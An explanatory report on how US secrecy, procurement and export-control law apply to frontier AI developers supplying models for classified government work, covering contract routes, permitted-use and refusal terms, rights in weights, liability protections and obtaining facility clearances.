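# Security clearances, federal contracts and export controls for frontier AI developers doing classified work

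## What classified AI work is and which laws govern it

Classified AI work is AI work that requires access to information the United States government has marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because its disclosure would damage national security. Examples include running a language model on a closed military network and training a model on intelligence reports. Some of the companies now in this market are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which all received awards in July 2025 from the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025).

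Frontier AI developers fit awkwardly into a security system that evolved around arms makers. A shipyard that builds submarines has one main customer, which owns most of the secrets. A frontier developer sells much the same model to the public, may employ many foreign nationals, and keeps its most valuable asset, the model's weights, in a file. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Secrecy law, procurement law and export law govern what the company may do with the file and who may have access to it. Each applies under different conditions, and a company can be subject to one without the others.

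### Levels of classification and the need to know

Presidents have made most of the rules on classified information. Congress has legislated on parts of the subject, but the usual instrument is an executive order, a directive from the president to the agencies, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. A new president can therefore rewrite much of the system without a vote in Congress. The basic text is still the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which provides for three levels. They differ in the harm that an official could reasonably expect from unauthorised disclosure:

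- Confidential: damage to national security.
- Secret: serious damage.
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

At each level, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about whether the information needs to be classified, the official must leave it unclassified. If there is significant doubt between two levels, the official must choose the lower one.

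Only government officials with written authority can make the original decision to classify information, and only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had someone produce it. A developer's weights are therefore not classified merely because they are valuable, dangerous or closely guarded. Company staff can apply classification markings, but only to carry over decisions that officials have already made. For example, an employee who summarises a Secret document marks the summary Secret.

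Nuclear weapons are a partial exception because a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, governs them. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the industrial security rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines the act's category of Restricted Data to include "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. The definition sets no condition on who produced the data, so a model that can work out warhead designs raises the legal question of whether its output is Restricted Data.

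A clearance alone does not entitle anyone to read classified information. To be an authorised person under the industrial security rule, an employee must have a favourable finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Whoever already holds the information determines need to know by asking whether the other person requires it for a task essential to a classified contract or programme. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who maintains a model for the Navy has no right to browse the files of an Air Force project. This scheme works well enough for human readers but is harder to apply to a model trained on the files of several programmes, since every user of the model may be able to draw on all of them.

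Two other labels often appear beside the three classification levels, but neither is a fourth level. Sensitive compartmented information is intelligence about or derived from sources and methods, and the Director of National Intelligence keeps it in separate formal access systems. A special access programme adds protection beyond what the information's level normally requires. "Controlled unclassified information" is government material that needs careful handling but is not classified.

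### Three bodies of law

A company becomes subject to secrecy law through access to the government's classified information. The Code of Federal Regulations defines access as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge" of classified information, so a technician who could see it on a screen may count even if the job doesn't require it. Companies normally get access through a contract, which the rule defines broadly to include licences, grants and cooperative research agreements, as well as bids and negotiations that involve classified material. The rule also covers classified information that the government gives a contractor outside any such agreement. Before access begins, the government must normally grant the company a facility clearance (a finding that the company may have access) and grant each employee concerned a personnel clearance (a finding that the person may have access).

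Five agencies oversee contractors under the industrial security rule: the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. Most companies deal mainly with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, a part of the Pentagon that also serves many other departments by agreement.

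Procurement law binds a company through the terms it agrees to when it signs a government contract. Those terms set what the company must deliver, what the government may do with the model, and who pays if something goes wrong. Most purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the common rulebook for federal buying. An agency can also use an other transaction agreement, a negotiated deal exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. No single agency runs the system, and each department has contracting officers with authority to commit it. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made the July 2025 awards. Its announcement described a "commercial-first approach", with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, as a partner in buying AI for other departments (CDAO, 2025).

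A company can decline contract terms it dislikes, but over several years of dealing with the federal government it is less free to do so than it seems, because the government is a powerful buyer. The law firm HSF Kramer reported in mid-2026 that the government had proposed contract terms giving it free rein over every AI tool it procures. The government can also bar a supplier from its systems and from its contractors' work on national-security grounds, which is known as a supply-chain risk exclusion. The Pentagon took this step against Anthropic in 2026 after the two failed to agree on permitted uses.

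Export law applies to a developer whether or not it has access to classified information or has consented to the rules. The law covers items, meaning products, software, and the technology for making or using them. The owner of a covered item must check whether a particular transfer needs a licence, which depends on the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian items and dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. Their main statutory basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items, technical data about them, and help given to foreigners in making or using them.

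An export can take place entirely within the United States. If a company in California shows controlled source code to a foreign engineer there, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's country. Exporters also use "classifying" an item to mean finding its entry on a control list, not making it secret. An unclassified item can still be controlled for export.

Export law can apply without a government contract. The clearest proof is a June 2026 letter in which the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences for two commercial models. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the department's claim of authority over an AI model novel, and several legal points remain open. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein went further, arguing that the government has enormous power to treat frontier AI as a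 security asset but no coherent legal framework for using it. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his argument. The criticism fits export law better than secrecy law because, although officials often classify too much, the 2009 order at least gives them a test to apply and requires them to describe the harm.

### Three kinds of work

The three bodies of law combine differently depending on what the developer is doing. Most of this work falls into three kinds, called cases A, B and C here.

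Case A is the supply of a commercial model to a classified network, one that the government has approved for classified information and keeps separate from the public internet. The developer hands over much the same weights that serve its ordinary customers, and these are not classified when they arrive. Users then type classified questions and receive classified answers, which perhaps nobody at the company ever sees. Procurement law is central because the contract determines what the government may do with the model. Secrecy law applies mainly to the people who install and repair the system. Export law continues to apply unchanged to the weights in their commercial form.

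In case B the developer adapts a model with classified data, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of documents. Cleared staff now do the core technical work, because they have to prepare the documents, monitor the training and check the results. The product is harder to categorise than in case A. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, information is derivatively classified when someone restates existing secrets or generates them "in new form", and a set of weights that can reproduce a Secret report may fit that definition. A cautious company will assume that it does until the government decides otherwise, and will keep the adapted weights away from its commercial systems. ITAR can also apply where the work serves a weapon or another military item.

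Case C is commercial research whose results the government regards as sensitive. The company uses its own researchers and money, has no classified contract for the work, and does not start from government information.

In December 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had also asked the companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the National Security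 Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, has challenged such reports. The pause request is therefore best treated as a disputed report.

It is unclear whether the company's discovery in case C can be classified. The White House order lets officials classify information about cryptology and the vulnerabilities of systems. It exempts basic research only if the research is not clearly related to national security, and a method of breaking widely used encryption clearly is. But the government must also own, have produced or control the information, and a company's own discovery does not obviously meet that condition. An NSA assessment of the discovery does, so the same finding could appear in both a classified government document and unclassified company files.

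The order also contains a procedure for contractors who lack classification authority but produce information they believe needs classifying. The contractor must protect the information and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The text does not limit this procedure to work done under the contract, so a developer with a government contract for case A would be unwise to assume that the contract has no bearing on a discovery it makes in case C.

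### What "export-control protection" means

Export controls protect American AI from foreign access by restricting the company that owns it. The company has to apply for licences, screen its staff and customers, and turn some of them away. When the June 2026 letter required a licence for access by any foreign person, Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the two models off for everybody.

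Export licensing does not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model's weights. The law leaves the physical and digital security of the weights largely to the developer, and VandeHei notes that the laboratories secure and police themselves.

In October 2026, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls and other tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. A developer that asks for export controls to protect it from foreign rivals is also asking for a regulator with power over its own sales.

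### Events from July 2025 to December 2026

- 14 July 2025: CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million.
- February 2026: President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*.
- 2 June 2026: The White House issued Executive Order 14409, which set up what HSF Kramer described as a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models before release.
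- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department sent Anthropic the export-control letter on its Mythos and Fable models, by Mayer Brown's account.
- 26 June 2026: A second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, Mayer Brown added.
- 30 June 2026: The department lifted the restrictions on both models, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.
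- August 2026: A federal judge in San Francisco found one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).
- 25 September 2026: A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, a ruling covered in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).
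- 29 September 2026: The administration presented a further executive order and an accord with industry, the subject of Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.
- 4 October 2026: News came that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would lead a new AI task force, in the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).
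- 13 October 2026: The administration had still not published its framework for AI models, Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions*.
- 2 December 2026: The NSA urged an immediate move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, in an announcement that, according to Anthropic and OpenAI, referred to their discoveries.
- 5 December 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint statement on those discoveries.
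- 8 December 2026: The NSA disputed reports that it had asked the companies to pause the research, as Barrett reported.

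## Choosing a contract and agreeing its terms

A frontier developer can reach a classified customer through an ordinary procurement contract, an other transaction agreement, a sale through a cloud provider or prime contractor, or a civilian purchasing schedule. The choice affects who negotiates with the government, how many of the terms are negotiable and how much outsiders can learn about the deal. Companies often use several routes at once. Whichever route it uses, a company needs a facility clearance if its staff will have access to classified information.

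### Routes to a government customer

| Route | Who holds the contract | Main rules | Speed | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary procurement contract | The developer | Federal Acquisition Regulation and the agency's own additions | Usually slowest | Award records in federal databases, rarely the contract itself |
| Other transaction agreement | The developer | 10 U.S.C. 4022 and whatever the parties negotiate | Faster; amendments can take days | Brief database entries, some behind a login |
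| Sale through a cloud provider or prime contractor | The provider or prime contractor | Its government contract, plus its private agreement with the developer | Fast if the provider already has a contract and an approved system | The main award, but often not the developer's share |
| Civilian purchasing schedule | The developer or a reseller | Federal and GSA rules, plus commercial terms where they don't conflict | Slow to join, quick to order from | Prices and discounts, but little about individual orders |

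The rules for ordinary contracts are changing. A 2025 executive order told agencies to cut back the Federal Acquisition Regulation, and they are doing so through "class deviations", standing permissions to depart from the published text. According to a procurement memorandum by the Department of Commerce (2025), agencies should issue their own deviations within 30 days of receiving each part of the model text. Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* reports that formal rulemaking has also begun, with proposed rules on competition, terminations and bid protests. A developer therefore has to ask each agency which version it uses.

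An other transaction agreement avoids most of this. Section 4022 of title 10 of the United States Code lets the Pentagon use one for a prototype that is directly relevant to its mission. The Pentagon must still hold a competition as far as practicable, and the project must meet one of several conditions. The usual condition is that a significant part is taken by a "nontraditional defense contractor", roughly a company that has done no Pentagon work under the full federal cost accounting standards in the past year. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as nontraditional contractors. If the Pentagon picked the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can award follow-on production, which may be worth far more than the prototype, without another competition.

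The parties to such an agreement have to write their own clauses on payment, intellectual property, disputes and termination. Regulations often fill gaps in an ordinary contract, but here there may be no regulation to do so. Gaps are more likely when terms are agreed quickly. OpenAI agreed terms for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed", and the company announced extra surveillance terms three days later.

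Other transaction agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, the main public website on federal spending, as the journalist Jack Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. An older procurement database listed them, but in February 2026 the government began redirecting its visitors to a site that requires an account for some records. Poulson found a $3.5 million OpenAI contract there with Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. It was the company's largest federal payout at the time, and almost nobody had written about it.

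A developer that sells through another company gives up direct control of the terms. The CDAO announcement of July 2025 listed several platforms through which military staff could already use commercial models, including Ask Sage, Advana and the Maven Smart System. Palantir runs Maven, and Poulson reports that Anthropic supplied Maven's language model during the 2026 war with Iran. When the other company is the prime contractor, the developer's limits on use bind the military only if that company has written them into its contract with the government. If the government breaks those limits, the developer usually has a claim only against the prime contractor.

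The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the civilian schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated offers. It is mainly a route to unclassified work, although any agency can order from it. Under the OneGov programme, GSA negotiates discounts for the whole government. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to take 40 per cent off its usage prices, with no minimum purchase. Its earlier offer had been $1 per user. OpenAI had already moved to charging by use, while Google was still offering Gemini at $0.47 per agency until mid-November. Anthropic made its deal during its legal dispute with the Pentagon, so losing one government customer does not necessarily shut a developer out of the civilian market.

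### The July 2025 awards

The Pentagon announced the four awards together, although Poulson dates OpenAI's signature to mid-June. Each has a ceiling of $200 million over two years. The ceiling is the most the government may spend under the agreement, and the company is not guaranteed any of it. Poulson found that by early 2026 the Pentagon had obligated, or legally committed, only $2 million to OpenAI, 1 per cent of the ceiling.

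Much more about the awards became public in September 2026, after The Intercept, a news site, sued for the contract papers with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government released more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes agreements that go well beyond supplying software. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy.

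All four agreements provide for the Pentagon and the companies to share information with each other. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on military operations and threats. The companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and what they expect future models to do. Google also agreed to report on adversaries' AI tactics. Some of these briefings are classified. Engineers and policy staff take part in tabletop exercises (simulations of real situations). The companies must also forecast the risks of their forthcoming models.

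Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this last duty creates a conflict of interest. She thinks the laboratories' forecasts have little evidence behind them and are skewed towards risks that suit the laboratories, such as an AI arms race. Her objection has merit if the Pentagon relies on the forecasts alone. But the developer often knows about a model's faults before anyone else, so the Pentagon would be worse off if the contract did not require the developer to report them.

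An amendment dated 27 February 2026 required OpenAI to embed engineers with the military to help it install and use the system. The engineers could work in combatant commands and theatres of operation. The government blacked out the entire section headed "System Oversight". The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet produced those companies' agreements for classified networks, so this is only weak evidence that their terms differ from OpenAI's.

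The most disputed passage concerns refusals, the cases in which a model declines a user's request. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that one document called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The document is labelled P00003, which in federal contracting normally means the third modification of an agreement. OpenAI and the government signed a separate paper on 6 February indicating that they agreed to a version of P00003.

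OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the final agreement does not contain it. The Pentagon also called the document a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later and said that the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

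According to both accounts, the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals. It has not been proven that this request ever became an obligation, and the signed paper of 6 February is not enough to settle the question without the attached text. A company can avoid this kind of uncertainty by keeping one complete copy of the agreement that includes every signed modification, and having the contracting officer confirm it.

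### Bargaining power

If the Pentagon spent up to the $200 million ceiling over eight quarters, Anthropic would receive an average of $25 million a quarter. That is about 0.15 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $17 billion according to Fortune's report on its securities filing. A year earlier, when quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, it would have been nearly 2 per cent.

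The award gives the Pentagon little leverage over a developer of Anthropic's present size. The Pentagon has more leverage when it threatens to exclude a company as a supply-chain risk, which can also lose the company business with other military contractors, or to terminate its agreements across the national security agencies. The Pentagon also had three other suppliers under similar agreements when Anthropic refused its terms.

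The developer has some leverage, because few companies can supply a frontier model and the Pentagon has committed to having the newest ones. That leverage is greatest before the company agrees to supply a model for a classified network, when the military has not yet built its work around it. Once it has, officials will see a threat to withdraw as a threat to operations.

### Permitted uses

The Pentagon's opening position is that it may use a model for anything lawful. The Department of War (2026) set this out in its AI strategy of January 2026, in a passage quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* (2026). The department told officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, a deadline that fell in about July. It also told them to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Defense One (2026) interprets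 this to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard that applies to force in general.

The case for such a clause is that elected leaders and the courts should set the limits on the armed forces, and that a supplier should not have a veto in the middle of an operation. One objection is that the law may lag behind the technology. For instance, an agency can lawfully buy some personal data from commercial brokers, and a model can combine such data on a scale that legislators never considered. The clause also lets the customer's own lawyers make the first judgement of what is lawful, and the company may see little of what happens.

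OpenAI agreed that the Pentagon may use its system "for all lawful purposes" and negotiated exceptions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract language in the same statement is narrower. It says the system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If none of these requires human control in a particular case, the clause as worded does not forbid the use.

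OpenAI relies on its technical arrangements to close the gap. The model runs only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices (hardware in the field, such as a drone), and OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need edge devices. Running only in the cloud is an obstacle for a weapon that has to work without a connection, but it offers weaker protection where a weapon can receive instructions over a network.

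The terms added on 2 March forbid intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, including through commercially acquired personal data. They address data brokers more directly than the original text did. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave it arguable whether the terms cover information on Americans that the military collects while pursuing a foreign target. OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement. Poulson points out that OpenAI's contract with Cyber Command was active at the time. Cyber Command shares a commander with the NSA but is a military command, not an intelligence agency, so the contract does not by itself contradict OpenAI's statement.

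OpenAI also maintains that the contract holds the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, even if the government later changes them. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, and Luke Versweyveld, an expert on contract law, examined that claim in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026). The published wording gives it limited support. It includes a date for only one rule, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons of 25 January 2023, which it cites for testing requirements. The other references are to "applicable law" or undated statutes, which a court could easily read as the law in force when the Pentagon uses the system. This matters because the president ordered an update of that directive in June 2026. A company that wants to keep the original standard should attach the text of the rules to the contract and state that later changes do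 not loosen it.

GSA first took a similar position for civilian purchases, then narrowed it. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". After strong objections from industry, GSA published a new draft in June that limited the licence to the purposes of the particular contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026) points out that the March draft also covered AI that contractors merely used in their own work. The final text normally excludes this internal use.

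The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, says it will remain policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment. GSA planned to add it to its schedule contracts in an update on 6 November. For existing contracts, the contracting officer decides whether to add the clause. Under the rules in Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, the change requires "appropriate consideration", meaning that the company should get something in return.

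Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Before the clause, Schedule contracts typically incorporated the seller's own commercial licence as far as federal law allows, according to Wiley's earlier alert, *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. A developer can no longer assume that its public usage policy will apply to a civilian agency. The clause does not govern the Pentagon's other transaction agreements.

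### Rights in data and adapted weights

When the government buys an unmodified commercial model (case A), it normally gets a licence to use the model, and the developer keeps the weights. The government's rights are less certain when the developer adapts a model with classified data (case B). Under the Pentagon's standard rules for noncommercial software, those rights depend largely on who paid for the development. If the government paid for everything, it gets unlimited rights and may give the software to a competitor. If both sides paid, it can generally use the software for government purposes. If the company paid for everything, the government's rights are much more restricted.

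Those rules suit weights badly. Their definition of software covers source code, algorithms and related material but does not mention weights, and one could argue that a file of numbers is a database. Adapted models are harder still, because the company may have spent billions of dollars on the original training and the government a few million on the adaptation. An other transaction agreement lets the parties write their own terms. At a minimum, they should name the base weights and the adapted weights separately, and specify who owns each, who may keep a copy and what happens to the copies when the work ends.

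GSA's drafts show how much depends on the wording. Under the March version, the government would have owned all "Custom Developments". Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) describes that term as broad enough to include any modifications, so a fine-tuned copy of a model would probably have qualified. The June version left the contractor owning the underlying model and the base models, and exempted it from disclosing its weights or trade secrets. It did not clearly settle who owns a fine-tuned copy.

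Both sides also need rules for the data that passes through the model. The June draft barred contractors from training models on government data. The October text protects "government usage context", meaning records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what it is doing in private. For example, a sudden rise in questions about one foreign port could suggest a planned operation even if no single question did. This protection resembles a proposal by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University.

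The July 2025 awards make this boundary harder to draw. Their stated aims include the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for military problems, and the companies receive datasets and briefings for this work. An engineer who learns from a classified briefing that models fail at a certain task will find it hard to forget this when working on the next commercial model. The contract should state which lessons the company may use in its commercial work.

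### Safeguards, updates and termination

A model's refusals come partly from its training and partly from software around it, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers. OpenAI calls this combination its safety stack and kept "full discretion" over it in the February agreement. The company can run and update the classifiers, and cleared OpenAI staff remain involved. This gives OpenAI a way to enforce its limits without going to court, if its staff can see enough of the military's use to notice a breach.

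Presidential policy has since moved the other way. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires the national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system their personnel depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. A classifier update that blocks more requests could count as a material modification, or even as degrading the system. OpenAI's discretion is compatible with the memorandum only if the government approves such updates in advance or the parties agree on a class of routine changes that need no approval. Outsiders cannot tell whether the redacted oversight section provides for either.

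GSA's March draft also tried to limit refusals, but it did not require contractors to retrain a model or alter its weights. Gibson Dunn inferred that it was aimed at refusals imposed while the model is running, and doubted the distinction would matter much in practice. The October clause instead lets the government test a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, objected that nobody knows exactly what the last phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version still left some room for political misuse, but less than the earlier drafts.

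Updates are a practical problem as well as a political one. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the Pentagon's January strategy requires the latest models to reach its users within 30 days of public release. Before promising that, a developer should check how long its own tests and the network's security approval will take. The contract should also set a date after which the developer no longer has to support an old model, since commercial developers retire models often. GSA's clause requires notice within seven calendar days of a material change that significantly weakens guardrails, increases bias or makes performance worse.

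Under an ordinary procurement contract, the government can terminate for default if the company fails to perform, or for its own convenience, in which case it pays for work already done. The company cannot terminate for convenience, and the standard clauses require it to keep working while a dispute is pending. It can negotiate for broader termination rights in an other transaction agreement. OpenAI has stated that it could terminate if the government violated the terms, but it has not published the clause. A useful termination clause would specify what counts as a violation, who decides whether one has occurred, and how long the government has to fix it before the service stops.

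The government's powers have grown on paper. NSPM-11 requires agency heads to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have shown a repeated pattern of conduct at odds with its policies. This also applies to subcontractors, so a developer cannot avoid it by selling through a prime contractor. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. On the civilian side, Will notes that GSA's clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. If the government terminates because of the contractor's breach, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25 per cent of the affected order's value.

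### Protection from lawsuits

A company may face claims from third parties if its model contributes to a death or a patent infringement. Federal law offers some protection, but less than a defence contractor might expect.

The government contractor defence comes from the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* A Marine helicopter co-pilot drowned after crashing into the sea, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the water pressure. The court held that a manufacturer can defeat a state-law claim over the design of military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

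The defence is weak for a standard commercial model. The court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number, and reasoned that the government then has no significant interest in how the hatch opens. A developer that delivers its ordinary model in case A is in much the same position as the helicopter supplier. The defence fits case B better, although it is hard to write a precise specification for behaviour that a model learns from data. Written warnings help meet the third condition, so a developer has a self-interested reason to take its risk forecasts seriously. If officials insist on fewer refusals after such a warning, the company should keep a record of the warning and of their response.

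Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, when a contractor uses a patented invention or copyrighted work for the government, with the government's authorisation or consent, the owner must sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims rather than the contractor. The owner can recover money but cannot get an injunction to stop the work. The protection covers only use for the government, so it would not normally cover copying books to train a commercial model before any contract existed. It also does not extend to trade secrets or to claims that arise abroad. The usual authorisation clause in federal contracts deals with patents, so a developer that expects copyright claims should ask for express consent covering copyright too. It should also check whether another clause requires it to reimburse the government for any damages.

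Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, goes further and allows the government to indemnify a contractor, which means paying its losses. An executive order applies this power to risks that are "unusually hazardous or nuclear", and the government has used it for dangers such as missile fuel and anthrax vaccine. An indemnity could cover large third-party claims beyond what the company's insurance pays, but the government can choose whether to grant one, and approval must come from a very senior level. The contract must define the risk, and the indemnity does not cover wilful misconduct or bad faith by the company's senior managers.

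Officials may not accept that a language model is unusually hazardous. The argument is easier to make for a model that helps select targets or control dangerous machinery than for one that summarises reports. The statute refers to contracts, so a developer with an other transaction agreement should get written confirmation that the indemnity applies. It should do this before the model goes into use, because the statute does not entitle it to an indemnity after an accident.

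## Getting the company cleared

A facility clearance is a finding about a company, not approval of a building. The *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026) from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, found that newcomers often confuse the two. One firm that already held an equivalent finding from an intelligence agency went through the Pentagon's whole process again because it did not recognise the term. A company needs separate permission to store classified material on its own premises.

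Some developers in case A may not need a clearance. If a cloud provider's cleared staff install and maintain the model, and nobody at the developer can see the classified questions and answers, the developer has no access to classified information that would justify a clearance.

### Finding a sponsor

A company cannot apply for its own clearance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the company must need classified information for a legitimate government purpose. The sponsor can act as soon as that need arises, even while companies are still competing for the contract. The rule also forbids a company from advertising its clearance. This is one reason outsiders seldom know which part of an AI company holds a clearance.

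The usual evidence of need is DD Form 254, on which the government specifies the classified access a contract involves and how the contractor must protect the information. According to MITRE, agencies rarely issue the form before they award the contract, so a newcomer may need a clearance to compete for the work but lack the document that would justify one. In MITRE's study, companies of every size complained about the missing forms. Six interviewees, a small number in a study that drew on 105 organisations, also complained that contracting staff were too busy to sponsor companies or did not know how.

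A prime contractor or cloud provider can often sponsor a company faster because it knows the process. The smaller firms in MITRE's study worried that this gave the sponsor power over them and let it see their proprietary information. A frontier developer can bargain harder than those firms, and should settle what the sponsor may see before handing over details of its investors or model.

### The application

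The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles most applications. Once it accepts a sponsorship, it sends the company a welcome email, and the company's deadlines run from that date. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide from the recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net, sets a day 20 deadline for governance documents and forms. An undated Department of Defense timeline then allows until day 45 for the first review, during which the key managers submit their background questionnaires and fingerprints.

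The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful business conduct. It signs a security agreement, DD Form 441, in which it promises to follow the industrial security rule and to admit government inspectors. It must also fill three posts:

- The senior management official has ultimate authority over the cleared operation and remains accountable for its security.
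- The facility security officer runs the security programme from day to day.
- The insider threat programme senior official looks for signs that the company's own staff may misuse their access.

One employee can hold more than one of these posts. Except in exceptional circumstances, each holder must be a US citizen with a personnel clearance at the same level as the company's clearance. A company that processes classified information on its premises also needs an information system security manager.

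The list of key managers includes anyone who holds a majority interest or can influence the company's management or its classified work. DCSA decides whether each of these people needs a clearance or whether the board can exclude them. To exclude someone, the board passes a resolution declaring that the person will have no access to classified information and is in no position to harm the company's performance of classified contracts. The board would find it difficult to make the second declaration about a founder who can order changes to what the model refuses to do.

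Companies also need to plan for turnover in these posts. A new senior management official can start work before receiving a clearance if the board passes a temporary exclusion and a cleared colleague can perform the security duties. The rule has no such exception for the other two posts, so a company needs a cleared deputy ready for each.

### How long it takes

DCSA publishes no average time for a facility clearance. *Getting a Facility Clearance* quotes the agency as saying it is "unable to provide a timeline due to many variables". DCSA does report times for personnel clearances, which the key managers need. In the first quarter of fiscal year 2026 (October to December 2025), the fastest 90 per cent of industry cases took 156 days for Secret and 227 days for Top Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). A company can avoid much of this delay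 by appointing key managers who already hold clearances. DCSA can also grant an interim facility clearance, at its sole discretion.

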